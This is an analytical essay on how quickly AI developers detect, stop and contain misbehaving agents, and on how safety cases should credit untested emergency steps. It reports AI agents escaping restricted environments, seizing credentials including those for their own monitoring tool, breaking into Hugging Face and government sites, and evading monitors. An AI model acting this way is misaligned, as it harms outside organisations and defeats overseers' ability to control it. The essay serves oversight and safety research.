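At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's internal systems. Responders began stopping the hacking tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, the agents had extended their access and obtained credentials, including some for the monitoring tool. This could have become a common-cause failure, because an intruder with such credentials might be able to silence the alarm.

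On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and the two companies soon realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

Shutting down the models took longer. By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack and locked down the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On July 29, staff found another version of the model still running and shut it down. A drill that measured only how fast staff could stop the models on their list would not have tested whether they could find that version.

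OpenAI also moved the model family's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the keys. These steps are similar to the isolated-network fallback in Anthropic's 2025 policy. OpenAI's response is the best public evidence so far that a developer can lock down a model's weights within days of deciding to, though these weights belonged to a research prototype with few users and no customers.

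Nearly eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet on July 8 and the alert on July 19. Responders then took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. Detection took about 98% of the total time, so a faster way to stop the tests would have made little difference on its own.

These response times come from OpenAI. It hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its main findings, and invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied the period from June 26 to July 13, which ended six days before the alert that started the response. OpenAI had asked for a narrower period, beginning on July 7, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes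 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Those researchers could check the response as well as the attack.

### The summer pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company paused afterwards. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided job by job what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning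 run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

The pause was real but partial. OpenAI wrote that it "did not halt all research", since some work resumed under stronger controls. Still, OpenAI reported great expense and delays to its research, far more than a two-hour stop in an exercise would cause. It also estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

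OpenAI's slowdown is the closest any disclosed event has come to the halt that developers promised for a dangerous capability. The company said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" capability threshold for hacking. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have crossed the threshold and tightened its monitoring. Many jobs involving Astra remained paused until staff had moved them to a more secure environment, while those that met the new requirements continued.

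It is hard to say how much the Astra finding contributed, because the company had just accidentally attacked another business and everyone knew about it. Executives would face much less pressure to stop over a disputed evaluation result that nobody outside the company had heard of. The earlier exercise simulated that situation by planting a false result.

### An alarm in 15 minutes

OpenAI changed its procedures after July. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it now pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company claimed that in July this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

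That prediction was about the past, but a real test came soon afterwards, on September 20, when a research model in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

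Detection time had fallen from days to minutes. The time staff took to act on the alert had fallen much less, from about five and a half hours in July to two and a half in September, still about two hours over the 30-minute target. Perhaps whoever acknowledged the alert assumed that the automatic shutdown would work, in which case the new safeguard made the old one slower. Ordering a stop on a small run and then checking that it had stopped might have revealed the fault, depending on its cause.

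OpenAI announced a broader pause on September 25, covering training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI would not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new training run to replace it.

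OpenAI resumed training on October 1. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the pause had begun 11 days earlier, which would be September 20, but Condon dated the decision to September 25. OpenAI may have stopped the affected run first and widened the pause later, so the wider pause may have lasted less than a week.

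During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents succeeded several times, and staff repaired the weaknesses before resuming. This was a much better recovery than the one in early July, when agents were back online less than two days after the rebuild. OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a harder route could still exist.

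Outsiders have reason to be careful with that assurance, because a 15-minute alarm is less reassuring if the agent can learn to avoid setting it off. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

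### A faster stop

In November, OpenAI described a central system called Control Room that can stop any research job. Each job has an identifier, and the software running the model must get authorization from Control Room before it answers a request. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for any job in which a model acts as an agent.

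CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) repeats a question from another outlet about how much damage an agent could do in 35 seconds. The time before the decision to stop the agent matters more. If a monitor needs 15 minutes to raise an alert and staff use the full 30 minutes they are allowed, the agent has about 45 minutes before the 35 seconds begin. The monitor can also trigger a stop automatically, which would save most of that time, but an automatic stop failed in September.

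If Control Room breaks down or an intruder disables it, every request to the models is blocked until it works again. That rule already applied to research on the most advanced models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The design is sensible because blocking a research model is nearly always the safer choice, unlike closing the condenser's valves at Fukushima, although each breakdown will interrupt a lot of work. OpenAI can also test Control Room on small jobs every day, and within a few months it could have enough results to support a fairly strong claim about this one step.

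### Incidents found much later

OpenAI took far longer to report some other incidents. In June, one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities only learned of it in September, TechSpot reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. The delay of at least two months could have come from slow detection, slow notification or both, and each would need a different fix. According to CNews, OpenAI's agents also took over a German website for programmers in the spring and used it as a forum, and the takeover became public only in September.

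Anthropic had a similar problem. *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure* (Young, 2026) and *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that its models had broken into three outside organisations. The evaluations involved dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, but Anthropic disclosed the break-ins at the end of July, about ten days after OpenAI's disclosure. On August 31 the company wrote that it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, which shows that a second company can stop some of its work.

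The table gives the published times. Blank cells are unknown.

| Incident | Detect | Decide | Contain | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal service, June 26 | Alert on June 27 | June 27: no need to stop | Service offline on July 5, but agents online again on July 8 | Software's maker on July 6 |
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | 8 days (alert on July 19) | Within 5 h 34 min of the alert | Stops began 5 h 34 min after the alert; last known model version stopped on July 29 | Hugging Face on July 20, public on July 21 |
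| German website, spring | | | | Public in September |
| Medicare portal, June | | | | Authorities in September |
| US government websites, summer | | | | Public on September 25 |
| Anthropic and three organisations, from April | By July 31 | | | Public by July 31 |
| OpenAI's training run, September 20 | 15 min, acknowledged 3 min later | | 2.5 h after acknowledgement, by hand | Public by September 25 |

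Three of OpenAI's alerts, on June 27, July 19 and September 20, have clear enough dates or times to judge whether a stop followed within an hour, and no stop came that quickly after any of them. If the chance of missing the one-hour mark were less than 37%, the chance of three independent misses would be less than 5%, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05.

The calculation assumes these were typical alerts, but they probably weren't, because an alert that staff dealt with in ten minutes would rarely make the news. OpenAI also changed its procedures between July and September, and again in November, so the three results don't describe the present system. Many other cases exist. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If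 companies published the time of each alert and each stop, including the uneventful ones, outsiders could estimate a failure rate properly.

### Plans and rehearsals

OpenAI already had a written plan, the "AI Safety Incident Response Plan", when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to add a protocol for agents that misbehave. But when it describes its response to the attack, it doesn't mention anyone following the plan in June or July, or drawing on an earlier drill. Staff may have followed the plan anyway, but the incident isn't evidence that the plan or a rehearsal worked.

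OpenAI promised to specify which teams must take part, which behaviours require escalation, and who has the right to pause work, isolate systems and approve their return to service. These promised improvements suggest where the plan was weak. Tabletop exercises are good at raising such questions. A scenario in which an agent behaved strangely during a hacking test, and nobody knew whether to treat it as a safety problem or a security problem, could have exposed these gaps in an afternoon.

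The incidents can also supply scenarios for later tests. IT Brief New Zealand describes an earlier case in which an OpenAI model deliberately bypassed a security check. The company responded by monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions, and by building new tests from incidents in use. It could also test its staff this way, by replaying the June 27 alert to a new shift and seeing whether they stop the test.

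### Stolen weights

None of these incidents was a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, and no developer appears to have publicly confirmed such a theft by early December 2026. Poor detection could partly explain this. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Assessments put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or below the third of RAND's five security levels.

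Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, a summary of a Vox report, describes a possible case of spying at OpenAI's offices, where a recording device stayed in a meeting room for days before anyone found it. OpenAI suspected an employee but saw no sign that he had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data. According to the same summary, a start-up's team got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in less than 12 hours. A thief with that access could read the response team's discussion of the theft.

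The Hugging Face response tested several steps that would also follow a theft, such as revoking credentials, cutting outbound traffic, locking down weights and warning another company. Detection was poor. At the earlier illustrative exercise's rate of 20 hours per copy, a thief could have copied a model nearly fourteen times between July 8 and July 19. Copying weights would probably have produced much more traffic than the agents did, though, so a monitor might have caught it sooner. The agents also weren't trying to sell anything. After a real theft, somebody would have to decide whom to warn about what the stolen model can do, and no known incident has required that decision.

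### Pausing while rivals continue

OpenAI paused twice in three months, which is better evidence that it is willing to pause than any exercise could provide. But neither pause tested whether the company would stay paused while a rival overtook it. The pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, which is short compared with the months it takes to develop a large model, and in early September, between the two, OpenAI introduced Astra as its most powerful model yet.

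Conditions for the September pause were also unusually favourable. By then, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, and both companies had to explain attacks by their own agents. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that Anthropic also moved to training without internet access. A company gives up less by pausing when a competitor accepts similar limits.

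OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and time pressure may have affected that judgement. According to Lebanon24, David Robinson, who oversaw transparency work in OpenAI's safety team until September, said that such pressure had made it hard for the company to be careful enough and had persisted despite better security. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. An outside reviewer could check whether the company met its conditions for resuming if it publishes them before the next pause begins.

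## What does an untested step do to a safety case?

Whoever approves a safety case, such as those OpenAI now requires for its agents, may find that it relies on an emergency step nobody has ever tried. A small safety case about weight theft, made up for illustration, shows the difficulty. Its top claim is that the risk from weight theft is acceptable, and this depends on two other claims:

- Theft is unlikely because the company's security is good.
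- If a theft does begin, the response limits the harm. Here this means that the thief never gets a complete copy of the model.

The only evidence for the response is a twelve-page written plan. The plan shows that a procedure exists but not that it would work, because a developer with a useless response could have written the same plan.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, distinguish a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". "We wrote a plan and reviewed it in March" is a measured claim, and "the plan would stop a thief" is a useful one. They expect developers to justify inferring the second kind from the first. In their example from the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. Fuselages had 1.73 holes per square foot and engines only 1.11, which seemed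 to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that aircraft with heavy engine damage had been lost, so the armour should go on the engines. A company's drill record can mislead in a similar way, because it covers only the emergencies that somebody thought to rehearse.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of defeater, or reason to doubt a claim or its support. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a past theft that the response failed to stop. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the fact that the person who timed a drill worked for the team taking it. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, a team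 may have passed a drill, but if everyone knew the date in advance, the result may not apply to a real theft.

Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) after seeing conventional safety cases work poorly for newer systems, such as autonomous ones that use machine learning. Developers must explain in ordinary language why a system is safe, search systematically for defeaters, and record how they dealt with each one. They should continue until they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

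At each step of the argument, the lower claims together have to guarantee the one above. This usually requires a side-claim that states a condition the step depends on. For example, if a developer cites a drill as evidence about thefts, the side-claim is that the drill resembled a real theft.

While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one. One open doubt about the response therefore leaves "the risk from weight theft is acceptable" unsupported, however good the rest of the argument is. An unsupported claim may still be true, but nobody should rely on it yet.

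Developers can resolve a defeater by showing that it is wrong. If it is right, they have to change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow them to accept it only if the chance that they have misjudged it, combined with the worst consequences of misjudging it, is below a threshold for concern. Small doubts can also add up, so ten of one kind might be acceptable but not a hundred. Doubt about an untested way of cutting off a thief will rarely qualify, because if developers misjudge it, the thief could take the company's most dangerous model.

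Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own safety cases because they want the argument to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend three rounds of criticism, by the team, by colleagues who did not work on the case, and by outsiders. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. An untested step should be one of the easier defeaters for outsiders to find, because they need only ask for the exercise records.

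### A shutdown that executives might not order

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. The developer claims that if criminals use AI to invent a new type of attack, it will detect the attack and take its model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut down the model.

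The evidence for the shutdown is a successful test of the emergency protocol, with a side-claim that the test represented real conditions. The defeater is evidence that decision-makers would not follow the protocol under pressure to keep the model online. So even a step that has passed a test can have a serious defeater if the test left out that pressure.

Barrett and colleagues then gave each part of the argument a hypothetical confidence:

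| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shut down the model within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

They gave another 0.8 to the side-claim that these activities follow one another without delay. Multiplying all the figures, which treats the parts as independent, gives a confidence of only 0.17 in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so this method supports no confidence at all. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3%, and this argument was only a fragment of a much larger safety case. Barrett and colleagues thought such high figures would be very hard to justify, especially for judgements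 about what people will do in future.

They also calculated which defeater would be more worthwhile to remove. Refuting a defeater about detection raised the overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the one about the shutdown raised it only to 0.20. But the shutdown defeater attacks the side-claim, and their calculation instead raised the figure for the evidence, from 0.8 to 0.9. If refuting the defeater removed all doubt about the side-claim, the overall confidence would also rise to 0.25. The smaller gain they found for the shutdown defeater therefore depends on a questionable choice of which figure to raise.

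Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely various defeaters were to be correct by asking 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play experts and revise their answers over several rounds. On average, the panel gave a 67% chance that developers' incentives discourage them from shutting a model down, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points over ten repetitions. The same model thus gives similar answers when asked again, which is weak evidence that the answers are right. A record of what executives did in a realistic exercise would be much better evidence.

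Barrett and colleagues concluded that such figures are more useful for comparing arguments than as absolute measures of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby had already warned about this. In August 2025 they added a note that they no longer recommend either method of combining confidence for general use, because they had developed more precise methods that account for why the lower claims support the one above.

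### "This step has never been exercised"

"This step has never been exercised" is an undercutting defeater. It gives a reason to doubt the inference from "we have a plan" to "the plan would stop a thief", but leaves open whether the step would work. The developer can't refute it by improving the wording of the plan.

Sometimes the developer can refute an objection to an untested step without a special exercise. If the step is to disconnect certain machines, and network engineers already do that every week for maintenance, then the step is routine, though the developer still has to show that it would work during an attack. Otherwise the developer can exercise the step or rewrite the argument so that it no longer depends on it.

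Evidence that a procedure works is weaker if a bad procedure would probably have produced it too. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor starts with 50% confidence that a step works. If 95% of developers with a working step have a written plan, and so do 85% of developers without a working step, learning about the plan raises the confidence only to 53%. Suppose also that a team with a working step would pass a difficult surprise drill 90% of the time, and a team without one 30% of the time. Passing that drill would raise the confidence from 53% to 77%. Passing an easy drill instead, which the two teams would pass 99% and 90% of the time, would raise it from 53% to only 55%.

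Repeating the same drill adds less support for the claim each time, because another pass is no longer surprising. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise looking for a different kind of evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were false.

| Step | Evidence that leaves the defeater in place | Evidence that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The specification of the monitoring software | An alert about a test transfer that the shift did not expect |
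| Decide | A policy that names who has authority | A deputy who orders a short but real disconnection on a public holiday |
| Act | A script that engineers have reviewed but not run | Test data blocked on every route within the time limit |
| Hold | An instruction not to reconnect too early | A team that refuses to reconnect while a sales director argues with it |
| Recover | A list of backups | A service that staff have rebuilt from those backups on clean machines |

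One successful exercise of a step removes the objection that nobody has ever exercised it, but usually leaves a narrower one, such as "nobody has exercised it when the company's messaging system was down". This is still progress, because the narrower objection specifies fairly precisely what the next exercise should test.

### Five steps in a row

An emergency procedure works only if every step does. Suppose, for illustration, that detecting, deciding, acting, holding and recovering each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all five succeed is

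$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

Now suppose that nobody has ever exercised the decision, and the assessor can say only that its chance of success is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.95. The chance that the whole response succeeds is then between

$$0.95^4 \times 0.3 \approx 0.24 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.77$$

The four tested steps are as reliable as before, but the response might succeed three times in four or only once in four. Together those four steps succeed 81% of the time, so ten points of uncertainty about the decision become about eight points for the response. Improving one of the tested steps from 95% to 99% would raise the response's success rate by only one to three points. The developer would learn much more from an exercise with its executives than from improving a script that already works.

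Leaving the decision out of the calculation would give 81%, which is higher than any result that includes it. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed that deleting part of an argument also raises the calculated confidence in their own methods. They answer that the remaining claims would usually no longer guarantee the top one, so reviewers have to check the logic before they calculate confidence. This omission is hard to spot when a developer publishes only the final percentage.

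The steps are probably not independent, since a well-run company is likely to be better at all of them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on systems built from several components, shows that multiplying the steps' success rates understates the reliability of a chain whose steps tend to succeed together. But if the decision succeeds 30% of the time, the whole response can't succeed more often than that, however closely the steps are linked. Adding up each step's chance of failure and subtracting the total from 100% gives a minimum success rate of 10%, which holds for any kind of dependence.

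### How doubt outweighs the claim

These calculations leave out how sure the assessor is of the figures. Barrett and colleagues give the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose forecasts of sun are wrong one time in twenty. A safety case likewise needs both the figures and a separate statement of how sure the assessor is of them.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out how to combine them when the assessor will commit to only one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure probability is below one in a thousand". Let p be the procedure's unknown probability of failure on demand, and let f(p) be a distribution that describes the assessor's beliefs about it. The probability that the procedure fails on the next demand is the average

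$$P(\text{failure}) = \int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp$$

The assessor is confident to degree 1 − x that p is below y, and says nothing more. Many distributions fit this statement. The least favourable one makes p as large as possible in both cases. If the claim is right, p is just below y, and if the claim is wrong, p is 1 and the procedure always fails. The average is then at most

$$(1-x)\,y + x \cdot 1 = x + y - xy$$

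With y = 0.001 and 99% confidence, the assessor can support a failure probability no lower than about 0.011, which is eleven times the claimed figure. With 70% confidence, this bound is about 0.30. In both cases, nearly all of the bound comes from the doubt, x. At 99% confidence, making the claim ten times stronger (y = 0.0001) lowers the bound only from 0.011 to 0.010. Keeping y at 0.001 and halving the doubt to 0.5% would lower it to 0.006.

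Bloomfield and colleagues call this reasoning unforgiving. An assessor who wants to support a failure probability of 0.001 by claiming 0.0001 needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. More confidence usually requires more evidence, and Bishop and colleagues note that assessors can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true.

The figures for a theft response would be less extreme. If an assessor is 70% confident that the response fails at most one time in ten (illustrative figures), the bound is 37%. At 90% confidence it is 19%.

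In the worst case, a procedure that misses its target fails every time. This is fairly realistic for untested procedures. GitLab's backup program failed whenever it ran, and a plan that relies on a script nobody has permission to run would fail in every theft. Other procedures that miss their target may fail only sometimes, and an assessor who has evidence against the worst case can include it in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad answer complaints about pessimism by pointing out that the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs and observations allow.

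A weaker claim can serve as a fallback. Strigini (2025), one of the researchers who showed the limits of software testing in 1993, argues that it helps to have high confidence in some other limit on the failure probability in case the main claim is wrong. If the assessor can be practically certain that p never exceeds a cap q, the bound becomes

$$(1-x)\,y + x\,q$$

If we are 70% confident that the response fails at most one time in ten, capping its probability of failure at 50% lowers the bound from 37% to 22%. For a theft response, a thoroughly tested automatic limit on outgoing traffic might provide that cap. Strigini says the fallback limits the risk at first but eventually stops helping as a system builds up a record of safe operation. A theft response has almost no such record, so the fallback could remain useful for a long time.

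Doubt can have a large effect even without the worst-case assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts to judge a safety function after they had seen a presentation, requested more information and discussed it as a group. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 0.01, but their remaining 10% of doubt raised the average implied by their answers to about 0.01.

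### When the untested step decides the case

An untested step can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the other safeguards. Suppose the developer in the five-step example will accept a completed theft no more than once in a hundred years, and the four tested steps still succeed together 81% of the time. The table shows how often the decision, which is the untested step, has to succeed for different rates of attempted theft. The figures are illustrative.

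| Thefts that begin | The response must succeed | The untested decision must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One in 200 years | 0% of the time | 0% of the time |
| One in 40 years | 60% | 74% |
| One in 20 years | 80% | 98% |

If thefts happen only once in 200 years, security alone is good enough, and the safety case would hold even if the response never worked. But the developer then needs strong evidence that thefts are that rare, and a few years without a theft can't provide it.

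If there is one theft in 40 years, whether the safety case holds depends on the untested step. The assessor believes that the decision succeeds between 30% and 95% of the time, and the case requires 74%. A series of difficult exercises could show whether the success rate is high enough.

At a rate of one theft in 20 years, the decision would have to succeed 98% of the time, which is above the assessor's range. Exercising the decision would still be worthwhile, but an ordinary good result wouldn't be enough to support the argument. The developer would also have to improve its security or the other four steps.

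If a model crosses a capability threshold before the security it needs is ready, a halt to training may be the only safeguard left for the safety case to rely on. In that case, a 30% doubt that executives would order the halt is a 30% doubt about the whole safety case.

An untested step can also be decisive when it shares a cause of failure with the safeguards meant to back it up. Suppose an automatic traffic limit stops 90% of thefts, and the human response fails between 23% and 76% of the time (illustrative figures). If the two are independent, between 2.3% and 7.6% of thefts get past both. But an intruder may have beaten the limit by taking over administrator accounts that the response team also needs. If the response always fails in those cases, 10% of thefts succeed, the same as with the limit alone. Such a takeover is plausible, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's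 own monitoring tool in July 2026.

Linked failures therefore have opposite effects on chains and backups. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* shows that multiplying probabilities gives too much credit to backups that tend to fail together. Its example is a system that needs at least two of its three components to succeed. If the components were independent, the system would have a 34% chance of failure. One plausible way of allowing for the measured link between them raises this to about 37%, although the paper stresses that this is an illustration and not a limit. A common cause, such as stolen administrator accounts, could have a much bigger effect.

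The most useful exercise for this developer would therefore begin after the traffic limit has failed and the intruder has gained control of the administrator accounts.

### Are such numbers spurious?

Many engineers distrust calculations like these. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. A study by Graydon and Holloway, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, examined 12 proposed methods and found that all of them could give implausible results after slight changes to the inventors' own examples.

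Even the way the parts of an argument combine can be unclear. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that a common notation for safety arguments leaves much of their logic to expert judgement. The methods also take a lot of work, and Diemert and Weber (2026) report in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* that earlier research found this extra effort discourages practitioners from using them.

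The critics are right that nobody should approve a safety case because of a calculated figure of 77%. That figure is the product of five guesses, so it is also a guess, although its precision makes it look like a measurement.

The range from 24% to 77% is more defensible because it shows how little anyone knows about the untested step. The 74% in the table is more useful still, because reviewers can use it to judge whether the company needs an exercise without knowing the true probability that the decision succeeds. If one theft begins every 40 years, reviewers who disagree about whether that probability is 80% or 90% don't need to settle their argument, since either figure is good enough. If one says 50% and the other says 90%, the company needs an exercise.

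Sensitivity calculations can also mislead, because they depend on the figures that stay fixed. If each of the four tested steps succeeds only 85% of the time, all four succeed 52% of the time, so the response can't reach the required 60% even if the executives never make a mistake. Supporting even 95% by testing alone would take 59 clean drills per step. The reviewer should therefore vary the figures for the tested steps as well before deciding which exercise to ask for.

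## How much credit should an untested procedure get?

Arranging a realistic exercise can take months, and a developer that wants to train a new model will usually ask for approval sooner. A reviewer then has to decide how much risk reduction to attribute to an untested step. There are three options, all of which nuclear regulators have used: no credit, limited credit based on analysis and expert judgement, or credit on condition that the developer tests the step soon and restricts its work in the meantime.

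### No credit until demonstrated

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The NRC then required plants to keep such cables apart, either with a barrier that resists fire for three hours or with weaker separation plus detectors and automatic sprinklers. In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material called Thermo-Lag turned out not to resist fire for as long as required. Instead of replacing it, some plants planned, without the NRC's approval, to send operators through the building to work valves and switches by hand.

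The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) proposed a rule on when such actions would be acceptable. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, objected to replacing physical protection with people, and noted that most of the 400 or more comments on an earlier draft were also opposed. The NRC later dropped the rule because it would not have reduced exemption requests much. It published the criteria in 2007 as guidance for its own reviewers, which does not bind the plants.

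*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, guidance from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tells plants not to rely on an operator manual action until a crew has demonstrated it. It also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but the action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions.

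The plant should choose the crew for the demonstration at random and use the minimum number of staff, rather than pick its most recently trained crew and let it prepare. Operators needed for the action can't also be fighting the fire. The plant should generally take no credit for equipment that the fire could reach. Under the last rule, an AI developer would take no credit for a theft response that depends on accounts or messaging systems the intruder may control.

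The best argument for this position is that it removes a developer's incentive to avoid testing. If a written plan already earns full credit, a test can't raise the credit and might reduce it, whereas a developer who starts with no credit has none to lose by testing.

However, the rule treats a careful plan and no plan as equally good. Some steps are too dangerous to demonstrate, so they would never earn credit, and a developer might stop working on them. The developer might also make up for the missing credit by exaggerating another claim, such as how unlikely a theft is. That would make the safety case worse, because nobody can test that claim with a drill.

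### Time to spare

A demonstration under calm conditions will usually be faster than the same action in a real emergency, so the NRC recommends allowing extra time. A door may be locked, a valve wheel may be stiff, or operators may have to put on breathing equipment. In 2004 the NRC asked six experts to work through examples and estimate how much time such problems add. In one example, a sequence took 24 minutes in an imaginary demonstration, and the experts thought it could take between 28 and 46 minutes in a real fire. They eventually agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The NRC describes this figure in its guidance but doesn't require it, partly because an action with hours to spare needs much less analysis than one with minutes.

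Engineers express the spare time as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{time available} - \text{time required}}{\text{time required}}$$

Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* explains that the time available starts when staff receive the warning, not when the accident begins. The time required includes diagnosing the problem and carrying out the action. The experts' factor of two is a margin of 100%.

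In the illustrative weight-theft exercise, the alert came at 09:00, staff closed the last route at 11:50, and the copy would have finished at 15:00. Staff had six hours and needed 2 hours 50 minutes, a margin of 112%. That would satisfy the experts, but the margin depends on the thief's speed, and a thief, unlike a fire, might speed up after learning how long staff need. At 120 gigabytes an hour instead of 100, the copy would have finished at 11:40, ten minutes before staff closed the last route.

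Under the *Safety Assessment Principles* of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, safety systems should start automatically and need no human help if a fault develops in less than about 30 minutes. A designer therefore can't make up for a weak safety argument by promising that an operator will take the right action within five minutes. This is an expectation that inspectors apply with judgement, not a law.

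An AI developer could follow the same principle by limiting how fast data can leave its network. Suppose an alert takes 30 minutes and staff have shown they can decide to disconnect the network and do it in another 45. Doubling the 45 minutes and adding the 30 gives two hours. To ensure that copying a 2,000-gigabyte model takes at least that long, the developer would have to cap outgoing traffic at 1,000 gigabytes an hour. If it can't enforce a cap, it should give the human response no credit against a fast thief, however well the staff perform in drills.

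### Credit from analysis and judgement

A reviewer who gives every untested step zero credit ignores useful information. Even without an exercise, a reviewer can see that a plan in which either of two deputies can disconnect a cluster is better than one that depends on a single executive. Under the NRC's guidance, a plant can also use a demonstration of a difficult action to cover an easier one. By the same reasoning, a developer that has disconnected a cluster that serves customers could claim some credit for disconnecting a research cluster. It would be much harder to justify claiming credit for the customer cluster after disconnecting only the research cluster.

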